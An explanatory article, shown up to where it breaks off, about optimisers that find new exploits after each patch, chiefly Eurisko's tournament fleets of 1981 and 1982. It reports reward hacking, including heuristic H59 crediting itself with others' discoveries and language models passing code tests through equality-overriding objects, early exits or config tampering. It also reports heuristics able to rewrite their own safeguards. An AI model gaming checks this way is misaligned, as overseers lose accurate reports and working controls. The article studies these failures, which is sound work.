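# Eurisko, digital evolution and other programs that found a new exploit after each patch

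## What happens when a loophole is closed and the search goes on

Many computer programs solve problems by search. They generate candidate solutions, score each one by a rule, and build new candidates from the best scorers. These programs have designed antennas, learned board games and written software. But the score only approximates what the designers want, and the search sometimes ends at a solution that scores well but is useless. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Designers usually close the loophole and run the search again, and in some cases it then finds another loophole.

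The best-known example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It designed a winning fleet for a naval war game in 1981 and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Similar sequences have occurred in simulated evolution, in trained game players and, as recently as 2026, in language models that write code. Many of these cases appear in two collections: *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which gathered 32 anecdotes from evolutionary computation and artificial life, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which added 26 from machine learning more widely.

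### Terms

An *optimiser* is any process that generates candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, starts with a population of random designs, scores them, discards the worst, copies the rest with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Reinforcement learning is another example. An agent acts by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward. Neither process needs any information about what the designers intended beyond the score.

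The *scorer* is the rule, test or measurement that assigns the score. In a video game it may be the points counter, and for a program that writes software it may be a set of tests. Researchers in digital evolution call it the fitness function.

An *exploit* is a solution that scores well in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. In a much-cited example, researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. They trained it on those points, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Such results are common because a loophole in the measure is often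 easier to reach than the outcome that the measure stands for. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives this explanation for evolutionary search.

A *patch* is a change to the rules, the scorer or the simulator, made to stop an observed exploit. One exploit followed by one patch makes a *round*. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from earlier ones. The agent stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

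Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment because reward flaws usually call for a new reward and environment flaws for a repaired simulator. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Both kinds count as exploits here, and both repairs count as patches, because after each one the optimiser resumes its search on a slightly altered problem.

The *search space* is the set of all solutions the optimiser can produce, including those the designers did not think of, so it can be much larger than they suppose. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to wire transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. They left out capacitors to make the task hard. One circuit earned a near-perfect score but turned out to be a radio receiver. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from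 nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to score well. The researchers had not considered that a circuit could use signals from the laboratory around it.

A *blacklist* is a list of forbidden solutions, with everything else allowed, and a *whitelist* is a list of the only permitted solutions. A school that blocks certain websites by name keeps a blacklist, while one that allows only twenty approved websites keeps a whitelist. If no teacher has heard of a website, pupils can open it at the first school but not at the second. Designers who forbid exploits one at a time, as they see them, are building a blacklist.

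### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a general argument about such blacklists in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Suppose that a decision rule ranks solution X highest, and that the designers object and add a penalty P, which they believe covers everything of that kind. The next choice may then be X', the solution most similar to X that does not trigger P. X ranked highest because some of its features scored well, and a close neighbour can keep most of those features and so most of the score. The optimiser needs no motive to get round the penalty, because it is running the same search with one region removed.

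Arbital predicts the problem only under certain conditions. The search must be able to move from a blocked X to a similar X' by the same criterion. The domain must be rich, meaning that X has too many relevant neighbours for the designers to be sure they have described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense. A rule against playing in the centre blocks what it should, because anyone can check the other eight squares. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program can contain an exact definition of a win, so its programmers do not have to keep patching its criteria for good play.

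The entry's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness, defined over states of the human brain. At first it behaves well, organising files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and the range of plans it can conceive grows to include giving people heroin. The programmers notice this plan before the AI carries it out, and they add a penalty of 100 units of utility for any event where the AI administers heroin to humans.

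The AI becomes slightly more capable, and its preferred plan now uses cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs. The AI next plans to research a new happiness drug that no schedule lists. With some work, the programmers define a broader category, the forcible administration of any psychoactive drug by the AI, and the research plans stop. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, since the penalty covers only what the AI does itself. The programmers extend the penalty to machines in general, and the AI plans to pay humans to do it. They then extend it to all non-voluntary administration of happiness-producing drugs by anyone, with an exception so that the AI does not try to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalise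 persuasion too, and the AI goes back to the rubbish.

The patches seem to work until the AI is capable enough to stop anyone from editing it. It then finds the option of looking after human bodies while altering their brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates. None of the six patches covers this, because the AI doesn't give anyone a drug.

Arbital describes the pattern in symbols. In round *i* the AI has preferences U<sub>i</sub>, and its best attainable plan is X<sub>i</sub>, which the programmers find undesirable. They add a penalty P<sub>i</sub>, which produces new preferences U<sub>i+1</sub>, and the AI settles on a plan that seems acceptable. Then the set of available plans grows, and the best plan under U<sub>i+1</sub> becomes X<sub>i+1</sub>, which resembles X<sub>i</sub> and differs from it by about enough to avoid the penalty. Each patch therefore works until the AI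 can consider more plans, and a test run directly after the patch would have found nothing wrong. This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real optimisers behave like this.

### A ranked list with numbers

The next exploit can also appear immediately, without any growth in the search space, if it already had the second-highest score. The list below illustrates this with an invented robot and invented numbers. The robot vacuums a flat and is scored by the weight of dirt that passes through its intake in an hour.

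| Solution | Score (grams) | Would the owner accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the dust bag on the carpet and vacuum the dirt up again | 95 | No |
| Empty the dust bag on the kitchen tiles and vacuum the dirt up again | 94 | No |
| Knock over a flowerpot and vacuum up the soil | 80 | No |
| Clean every room properly | 60 | Yes |
| Clean only the hallway | 25 | Hardly |

The first search ends with the robot emptying its bag on the carpet, for a score of 95 grams. The owner sees this and forbids emptying the bag on carpets. The other scores in the table stay the same, so the next search ends on the kitchen tiles, with a score only one gram lower. The owner forbids emptying the bag on tiles, and the search ends at the flowerpot. The robot cleans the flat only after a third ban, on flowerpots. Cleaning scores 60 grams, as it would have from the start.

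This took three rounds because three exploits scored above the best intended solution. If there are *k* such exploits and each patch removes only the top one, the designers need *k* rounds. A wider patch can remove several exploits at once. A ban on emptying the bag anywhere during a run would have removed the first two, but it would also have stopped the robot from emptying a full bag for good reasons. Wide patches often block legitimate behavior in this way.

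A penalty works like a ban only when it is large enough. A ten-gram penalty lowers the carpet trick to 85, below the tiles. The same penalty lowers the flowerpot to 70, which still beats honest cleaning, so the flowerpot penalty has to exceed 20 grams. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) multiplied the penalties in simulated rule systems by factors from zero to twenty and left the gains unchanged. It concludes that search keeps adapting toward loopholes that fit the changed constraints as long as the rule system still offers a reward.

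The owner sees only the row of the table where the search stopped, and has to guess how many bad rows lie between it and the first good one. Designers of real systems are usually in his position, but experimenters can build a scorer whose gaps they already know. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a language model to write programs and rewarded it for passing tests with three known gaps: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, make the test run exit early, or tamper with a configuration file of the test software. When they closed some of the gaps, the model's exploits moved to whichever gap still earned reward, just as the owner's search moved from the carpet to the tiles. Because the experimenters chose the three gaps themselves, the result doesn't show how many an ordinary set of tests contains.

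An optimiser does not necessarily find every loophole. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and the scorer recorded success in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. The agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucination keeps changing the appearance of every monster on the screen, and when one eventually looked like the Oracle, the scorer counted it as the Oracle. According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier methods had not found this exploit in NetHack, and the researchers suspected that their stronger search had reached rarer parts of the game. The loophole had been there all along, but the scorer would have looked sound to anyone watching the weaker agents.

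### What counts as a case

A story can help show what happens after a patch only if it includes the first exploit, the patch, what the optimiser did next, and how the sequence ended. The sequence may end because a patch held, because the designers gave up or changed the task, or only because the account stops there.

The famous CoastRunners example does not meet this test. Dharna and colleagues record no patch, so the example shows that exploits exist but not whether a second one would have followed a fix.

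A patch that worked at once counts as evidence against the pattern. Whidden's raised threshold is one example. Another comes from a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. A trained controller astonished physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for a different purpose and put a dangerous mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it controlled the plasma without the strain. This patch removed part of the search space, whereas a rule against straining the machine would have left the controller free to look for other ways to strain it.

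Penalties can work too. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in language models, reports that a flat penalty on detected hacks let true performance recover and keep improving through training. On two other sets of programming problems, larger penalties reduced the rate of hacking from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the other.

Many accounts leave it unclear whether a new exploit followed a patch, because they were put together years later from the memories of several people. One example comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. The agents earned reward for damage, and some enemy units have shields that regrow, so the agents let the shields recover and then struck them again. Dharna and colleagues write that after a patch for this, the agents broke the simulator by running out of the zone in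 which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle competently. The researchers then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. But Jakob Foerster, whose recollection the paper prints, places the second exploit in the "first experiments", which ran without reward shaping, and the reward for damage was a form of shaping. The two exploits may therefore belong to different set-ups, with no patch between them. Both are well attested by people who saw them, but their order is uncertain, so we can't tell from this case what a patch led to.

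## Eurisko in 1981: how the program designed its first winning fleet

The record of Eurisko's first fleet is clearer than that of the StarCraft agents. Lenat described the program, the fleet and the tournament in *EURISKO* (1983), which he submitted thirteen months after the event. A magazine for players of the game had already printed the full list of ships. The two sources disagree on some details, but not on what kind of fleet it was or how it won.

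### The game

Trillion Credit Squadron is part of Traveller, a science-fiction game published by Game Designers' Workshop. Lenat calls the task naval fleet design, though the ships are spaceships. Each player designs a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, then uses it to fight another player's fleet.

The player first designs individual ships. Each has about 50 parameters, including armour thickness, engines, fuel, computer and weapons. Most choices involve trade-offs. Johnson (1984) explains in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that a powerful engine makes a ship faster but may need more fuel, and that armour protects a ship but makes it heavier and harder to manoeuvre.

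The player then combines up to 100 ships into a fleet. Players list the other conditions a fleet had to meet in 1981 in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum thread started by collins355. A fleet could have no more than 200 pilots, and every ship had to reach an acceleration of 1 g. Ships that could collect fuel from gas giants had to provide at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel capacity. The full rules were well over a hundred pages long.

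Players make few decisions during a battle. They choose which ships fight in the front line and which wait in reserve, and they pick targets. Lenat calls most battles tactically trivial. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, one Traveller player considers the lack of manoeuvre a major weakness of the combat rules. For Lenat, this limitation was an advantage, because a computer can score a fleet design by simulating battles if the design determines the outcome.

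There were far too many possible fleets to test them all. Each ship had 50 parameters with about ten values each, which gives about 10<sup>50</sup> possible ships, many of them illegal, and even more possible fleets. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under fixed limits, and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. Most entrants brought something similar. A linear model adds up the effects of each choice separately, so it can miss advantages that appear only when two rules combine, and Eurisko's fleet had several of these.

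### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers, but the share of its new concepts that were any good then fell from 62.5 percent to below 10 percent, according to Johnson. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and he designed Eurisko to change its heuristics as well as its concepts. Changing the heuristics proved much harder than he had expected, as Lenat and Brown recount in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

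Eurisko stores each concept as a *unit*, which resembles a form with named slots. For the game, Lenat typed in 146 units, from general ones such as Ship, Weapon and Damage to particular weapons such as MesonGun. The Worth slot holds a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful the concept is. The MyCreator slot holds the name of the person or heuristic that created the unit. Heuristics are also units, each with its own Worth, so one heuristic can examine, alter or create another.

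Eurisko repeatedly changed a fleet, for instance by altering the number, size or weapons of its ships, and discarded designs that broke the game's rules. It then simulated a battle between two fleets, which took 2 to 30 minutes. Lenat added heuristics that could end a simulation early by projecting a winner if one side's lead kept growing, or a draw if neither side's strength changed for several rounds.

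After each battle, Eurisko compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. If the winner had both more ships and thicker armour, for example, "build more ships" and "build thicker armour" would both explain the result. Eurisko checked these rules against the battles it had already recorded. If both survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the other, and simulated more battles between them. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different fleet next. The surviving rules restricted later changes, so the search became less random over time.

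Lenat entered the energy gun on 4 June 1981 with a Worth of 500, which later fell to 100 as ships carrying it kept losing. Over many tens of simulations, Eurisko found that a fleet could buy enough armour to make its ships immune to energy guns, and from then on almost all ships had that much. Eurisko had to infer the cause of the defeats from which fleet had won, and it drew the rule that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Energy guns are useless at long range, but the main reason they lost was the armour. Lenat thought the rule was good advice anyway.

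Scores came from Lenat as well as from battles. Each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He later credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, though he attributed all the innovative designs to the program. He had never played the game or seen anyone play it.

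Johnson writes that Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles over several weeks, which is possible but high. The energy-gun unit dates from one month before the tournament. If a single machine had run for 12 hours every night of that month, it would have had an average of just over two minutes for each battle, at the very bottom of the range Lenat gave. Lenat sometimes ran several machines at once, which would have left more time per battle.

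### From twenty ships to ninety-six

Lenat started the search from a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun. Eurisko changed this fleet at random at first, but soon found that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and more armour. More ships meant smaller ones because the budget was fixed at a trillion credits, which could buy twenty ships at 50 billion each or a hundred at 10 billion. Over many battles the ships became slower and less agile as their armour grew, and large numbers of small missile weapons gradually replaced the huge guns.

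Eurisko condensed many of these results into one heuristic, that the right choice in fleet design is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, and the limit was 100. Its main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and one small weapon of each type instead of none or many.

Eurisko found its strangest ships by accident. In one simulation, an otherwise awful fleet could not lose completely because its last survivor, a lifeboat, was too small and agile for any of the large ships' weapons to hit. Eurisko then made it a design rule to include one such ship in the fleet. In the published list, a ship of this kind costs less than a thousandth of the budget.

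But an opponent might bring an unhittable ship too, so another heuristic led Eurisko to search for a design that could destroy one. It eventually found a ship with no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible targeting computer and one enormous particle accelerator. Players usually ignored that weapon because its broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim. Any normally armed ship would have quickly destroyed this one, so it was useful only against unhittable ships. No other entrant brought one, which slightly disappointed Lenat.

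The thread that collins355 started reproduces the published list, and the players there discuss what each class was for.

| Class | Number | Tons each | Role, as players read the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Heavily armoured missile ship for the front line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker, needed to satisfy the refuelling rule |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carries a large meson gun against big ships |
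| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Carries a large particle accelerator against unhittable ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small ship that is almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Small fighter, purpose unclear |

The 75 main ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build, according to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction of the event. The list matches Lenat's description on the total of 96 ships and the 75 main ships, but it has more specialist ships. Lenat mentions one unhittable ship and a couple of ships to kill such ships, while the list has seven of the first kind and three of the second.

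### The battles

Lenat took the fleet to the Origins tournament in San Mateo, California, on the weekend of 4 July 1981. The tournament had six knockout rounds, and fleets returned to full strength after every battle. A typical opposing fleet had about 20 large ships with light armour, one huge gun each and many energy weapons. Experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleet because it had almost no large guns.

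Lenat gives approximate numbers for a typical battle:

| Exchange of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the battle | 96 | 20 |
| After the first | 81 | 15 |
| After the second | 70 | 11 |
| After the fourth | 46 | 1 |
| After the fifth | not given | 0 |

Ship for ship, the conventional fleet was far more destructive. In the first exchange its 20 ships destroyed 15 of Eurisko's 96 and lost only 5. But those losses were 16 percent of Eurisko's fleet and 25 percent of the opponent's. In the second exchange, Eurisko lost 14 percent of its remaining ships and the opponent lost 27 percent. The opponent was losing firepower faster than Eurisko, and the gap widened with each exchange.

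The armour helps to explain these numbers. Most of the large ships sank one of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange, presumably with their one huge gun, but their many energy weapons could do little against the armour. Opponents who had spent much of their budget on energy weapons therefore gained almost nothing from them.

The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before either side fired, and later ones gave up during the first or second exchange of fire, so only the first can have fought such a battle to the end. Most of Eurisko's battles took a few minutes, compared with two to four hours for most battles in the tournament.

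The fleet was good for little outside this tournament. A player in *HG Starships* points out that none of its ships could make an interstellar jump without external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw to a safe distance and wait about 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This weakness didn't matter in the tournament because it consisted of single battles.

According to the blog Hobby Pages, Origins was one of three national contests for the game that year. Conventional fleets won the other two, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, and there was no play-off. The blogger thinks Eurisko's fleet would have beaten both winners, which seems likely given how conventional fleets fared against it in San Mateo.

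### Loopholes between rules

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found anomalies, chance interactions among rules and unrealistic loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen. Each rule involved was reasonable enough by itself. He did not claim that the program had discovered principles of naval warfare.

The clearest example is how Eurisko chose crew sizes. When enemy fire hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. A separate rule set how many people a ship needed. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew left 100 people, enough to keep the ship fighting as before. The published list gives the main ships a crew of 131, but the trick works with any number above 100 if the ship needs no more than 100.

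Another loophole let Eurisko use weapons as armour. Most of its ships carried a single laser among about 50 groups of weapons. The laser was useless in combat but was there to absorb damage, which Lenat attributes to the unrealistic way the rules applied hits. Two players in *HG Starships* suggest how this could have worked. One recalls that the defender chose which system in a category a hit removed, so a player could give up the laser and keep the missiles. The other mentions a rule under which hits reduced a lone group of weapons one step at a time. On either account, a cheap and useless weapon could take damage that would otherwise have fallen on a useful one.

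The loophole with the largest effect combined the unhittable ship with the repair rules. A player could withdraw damaged ships for repair while others held the front line. Normally the ships holding the line would take damage in turn, but a player with an unhittable ship could leave only that ship in front, repair everything else and restart the battle. The player could repeat this until the battle was going well. A fleet with such a ship could not lose to an opponent who had no way to destroy it.

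Lenat needed this only in the final. His opponent there also had heavily armoured ships with low agility and few large weapons, so Eurisko's usual advantage was much smaller. But the opponent had no unhittable ships and nothing that could destroy one. Lenat explained what would happen if Eurisko began to lose, and the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

Lenat describes the runner-up's fleet as similar to Eurisko's but less extreme, and Hobby Pages argues that it too would have beaten all the conventional fleets. Neither account mentions a program behind it. If a person designed it unaided, a human player could have made Eurisko's main discovery, that many small armoured ships beat a few large ones. Eurisko's clearest advantage over the runner-up was its pair of specialist ships, which had come out of accidents in simulated battles.

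Whether the fleet counts as an exploit depends on whose intentions matter. Lenat wanted to win, and the fleet won. The tournament's organisers had expected fleets that looked like real navies and changed the rules afterwards, so from their point of view the fleet exploited the rules.

The tournament would be difficult to replay now. A player, petedavies, tried to reconstruct it some 35 years later but could not establish which edition of the ship-design rules the organisers had used, or whether they had added special rules. More evidence may exist, since *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the program and files on the game turned up in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death.

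### The heuristic that credited itself

Eurisko could not change the tournament rules that scored its fleets, but it could change the scoring rules inside its own program, where it produced a different kind of exploit. Lenat also used Eurisko to search for better heuristics, and a heuristic gained Worth when the program's records listed it as the source of valuable discoveries.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not see what it did so well. They monitored it and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising new conjecture appeared, and did nothing else useful. In Johnson's description of the same behavior, the heuristic looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots.

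The obvious patch is a rule that no heuristic may add its name to a discovery it did not make. This would have blocked H59, but a heuristic could still raise its own Worth directly or remove the names of other heuristics. Lenat's more basic objection is that Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code, so they could have rewritten any safeguard he added.

In one experiment, Eurisko copied a heuristic called H12 and loosened the copy's test of when it might apply by replacing an AND with an OR. The copy then passed this test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change. One forbade replacing AND with OR in any such test, and a broader one forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Eurisko followed each rule only some of the time, recorded how well it worked, and eventually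 kept the first and a variant of another. This is a sensible way to treat advice that may be wrong, but a poor way to protect a scorer, because the search can weaken or delete the rules that are supposed to constrain it.

Lenat had a similar problem after giving Eurisko units about Lisp, the language in which it ran. The program worked out the concept of an atom, one of Lisp's basic elements, and could then overwrite data attached to atoms, destroying its own working environment. Lenat then found the program hard to stop. Eurisko also produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, but by luck this heuristic was among the first it eliminated.

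For H59, Lenat and his colleagues finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Unlike a ban on one trick, this blocks every change to the protected code, including changes nobody has thought of. It also stays in place however the heuristics change, because they cannot edit it. The tokamak team made the same kind of repair when they removed the coils.

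The designers still have to protect the right parts of the program. Eurisko used the MyCreator slot to record which heuristic had made each unit, so heuristics had a legitimate reason to appear there. If they could write in that slot themselves, H59's trick would have worked even with the scoring code locked. To prevent it, the protected code would have had to make the entries or check them. Lenat does not explain which parts he protected. He reports no later heuristic that got round the repair, but he also does not say how long Eurisko ran with it or whether anyone looked for one.

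Protected code would not have stopped the fleet either. The crew of 101, the lone laser and the endless repairs all obeyed the rule book, which Eurisko had never been able to change. To stop them, the organisers had to change the rules.

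## Eurisko in 1982: the changed rules, the second win and how far the story can be trusted

The organisers changed the rules, and in July 1982 Eurisko won the tournament again with a new fleet, this time on the University of Maryland campus in Baltimore. The second win made Eurisko the standard example of a program that finds a new exploit after a patch, but it left much less evidence than the first. A magazine printed the 1981 fleet ship by ship, but no list of the 1982 fleet or copy of the final rules has turned up. The surviving evidence is a few short passages in two papers by Lenat, his later remarks to two journalists, and a draft of possible rule changes in a computer archive.

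### The changed rules

Lenat's main paper on Eurisko gives one clear example of a patch. The unhittable ship could hold the front line while the rest of the fleet made repairs, so it became almost useless when the organisers prohibited repairs. Lenat adds that the changes nullified most of the unusual features of the 1981 fleet. They also made large weapons much cheaper, presumably to bring back the big ships the organisers had expected.

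A companion paper, *The Nature of Heuristics II*, describes two more patches. In it, Lenat discusses a heuristic that suggests letting one thing fill two roles. A fighter normally needs a carrier to bring it to the battle, but Eurisko tried fighters that had just enough equipment to get there by themselves and then threw it away. The publishers changed the rules so that nobody could build one in 1982. The same heuristic led to warships that doubled as fuel tankers. A fleet had to keep part of its tonnage behind the lines as tankers, and if these were warships, they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors made this exchange slower.

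The two papers disagree about the unhittable ship, which was illegal in 1982 according to the companion paper but only pointless according to the main paper. The published 1981 fleet also contains no fighter that travelled by itself. In the copy on Hobby Pages, the three small fighters ride in larger ships and cannot make an interstellar jump themselves. Eurisko may have used the trick only in simulated battles.

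The fullest source on the rules is *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments. Housman made fifteen proposals, and two readers added comments under the initials BE and THS. The copy in the archive dates from 4 February 1982, five months before the tournament. Its file name includes Lenat's initials, DBL, so he had probably seen the proposals by then.

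Housman does not mention Lenat or Eurisko. He writes that the winners of the first year's tournaments were "Rocks", or hollowed-out asteroids, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. This fits the published list of Eurisko's fleet, but it fits less well with the report on Hobby Pages that conventional fleets won the other two national contests, so Housman may also have had smaller events in mind. He treats the loopholes as ones that players in general were using, and some of his proposals are unrelated to Eurisko.

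He considers missiles by far the greatest problem because they weigh nothing and never run out. Eurisko's 75 main ships relied on them. Under his proposal, each launcher in a turret would hold ten missiles, and any more would take up space in a magazine. But a typical battle against Eurisko in 1981 lasted five exchanges of fire, so the limit would hardly have affected its fleet. It would have mattered more in battles between two armoured missile fleets, some of which had lasted more than 400 turns without a result.

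To counter ships that are impossible to hit, Housman suggests that a roll of 12 on two dice should always hit a fighter. A 12 comes up once in 36 rolls on average, so a lone fighter under fire from 100 weapons would have a 94 percent chance of being hit at least once, and it could not hold the line for long. But Eurisko's unhittable ships weighed 1,000 tons, and if "fighter" meant only the smallest craft, the rule would not have applied to them. BE proposes a wider version, in which a 12 against any ship allows a second roll with 6 added.

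Housman would also abolish repairs in tournaments, which he calls complicated and unrealistically fast. This would have stopped the same trick in another way.

Another proposal helps to explain why most of Eurisko's ships carried a lone laser just to absorb damage. Housman complains that designers buy a single battery of weapons that they don't mean to fight with. They do this because hits reduce a lone battery step by step instead of destroying it. He proposes that the first hit should destroy such a battery if its weapons are in turrets, except on ships under 500 tons. One of the two explanations that players gave in *HG Starships* was therefore right about the rule. Housman's complaint also shows that other designers were using the trick by the end of 1981, though they may have copied it from Eurisko's published fleet.

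Housman's proposal on emergency agility was probably aimed at fleets other than Eurisko's. Emergency agility is a setting that makes a ship harder to hit, and Housman objects that small missile ships with either of the two simplest computers use it all the time. He proposes making them fire without computer help and with a penalty of two on the dice. Eurisko's main ships had a better computer, so they don't fit his description. Its three small fighters may have used the setting, but this is only a guess. According to the published list, they had powerful engines but a normal agility of zero, and later players could not work out what they were for.

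Housman's proposal to let players abandon damaged ships was one of a group of suggestions for making the tactics more varied. It did not address any known exploit from 1981. An abandoned ship could not fight again, and nobody could recover it during the battle.

The table compares the draft with what Lenat reports about the final rules.

| Feature of the game | Use in Eurisko's 1981 fleet | Housman's proposal | Lenat on the 1982 rules |
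|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | The fleet could recover behind an unhittable ship | Abolish them | Prohibited |
| Unhittable ships | One could hold the front line alone | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter | Illegal in one paper, useless in the other |
| Ships behind the lines | Armed tankers changed places with damaged ships | Tugs and fuel tanks may wait four turns away | Changing places takes longer |
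| Huge guns | Almost none | Only one weapon hit in 20 falls on them | Much cheaper |
| Missiles | Main weapon | Limit the supply | No information |
| Lone batteries | Absorbed damage | The first hit destroys them | No information |
| Abandoning ships | None known | Allow it | No information |

The two sources agree on repairs and may describe the same change to ships behind the lines. They differ on the huge guns, which Housman wanted to make harder to knock out, not cheaper. Some of his proposals may therefore have reached the final rules, but we cannot tell which from the draft. He had tried them all in consolation rounds, games for players already out of the main competition, and planned to use them in regular play only after official adoption. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules about a week before the tournament.

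### Fast ships with no armour

Lenat describes the 1982 fleet in only a few sentences. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, whereas the main ships of 1981 had been slow and heavily armoured. The fleet still had no large weapons, although they were now cheap. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had the year before. One type of ship had great offensive power and practically no defence. Presumably it carried many small weapons, since the fleet had no large ones. In the final, this ship made the opponent resign without firing a shot, so the final did not show how well it could fight.

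Some changes in 1982 had nothing to do with closing loopholes. Players in a discussion with Spinward Flow recall that the tournament moved from technology level 12 to 13, which changed the equipment designers could buy. Pete, in *CT Only*, a forum thread about the two tournaments, adds that fleets could have more pilots. Hobby Pages suggests that the organisers planned to raise the technology level every year. Eurisko would have needed a different fleet in 1982 even if nobody had objected to the first one, so not every difference between the two fleets is a response to a patch.

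Eurisko designed the new fleet using heuristics from the year before. Many of its best designs and design rules were now illegal or useless. A rule such as "build thicker armour" came from battles under the 1981 rules, and it can fail when armour protects less or speed matters more. Lenat writes that most of the general heuristics, such as the "nearly extreme" one, were still valid.

This heuristic recommends a choice near one end of the possible range but does not specify which end. The slow, armoured ships of 1981 and the fast, unarmoured ones of 1982 lie near opposite ends of the ranges for speed and armour. The heuristic could therefore still apply after a rule change that reversed the best design.

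It also makes the search much smaller. If a program tries only two values for each of a ship's 50 parameters, one near each end of its range, about 10<sup>15</sup> of the 10<sup>50</sup> combinations remain, though that is still far too many to simulate.

Lenat does not explain why the heuristic worked in both years. A likely reason is that both versions of the game had a fixed budget and many thresholds. Armour that makes a ship immune to a common weapon is very valuable, while slightly less armour may cost nearly as much and stop very little, so designers do better to buy enough for immunity or save the money. Stopping just short of the extreme is also often better than going all the way. For example, one small weapon of each type costs little and may be useful. The main ships of 1982 went to the full extreme of having no armour at all, so Eurisko cannot have followed the heuristic strictly.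 Lenat credits the heuristic only with the ship that had practically no defence.

Eurisko had little time to learn new heuristics under the final rules. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in 1981 for the program to find a winning fleet. By the time he wrote his paper, Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of machine time on fleet design. One computer running nonstop for a week provides 168 hours, so most of the work must have come earlier unless he used many machines. But if he had Housman's draft in February, he could have prepared for several of the likely changes long before the organisers' announcement.

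### The ship that fired on itself

The best-known story about 1982 is that Eurisko's fleet sank its own damaged ships. Many people know it from Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 *New Yorker* article. *How David Beats Goliath*, a blog post on game design, quotes a passage from the article in which Lenat admits that such solutions are "socially horrifying". Lenat told Gladwell that the new rules took account of fleet agility, or how nimble the fleet was as a whole. A damaged ship lowered the fleet's agility, and sinking the ship raised it again.

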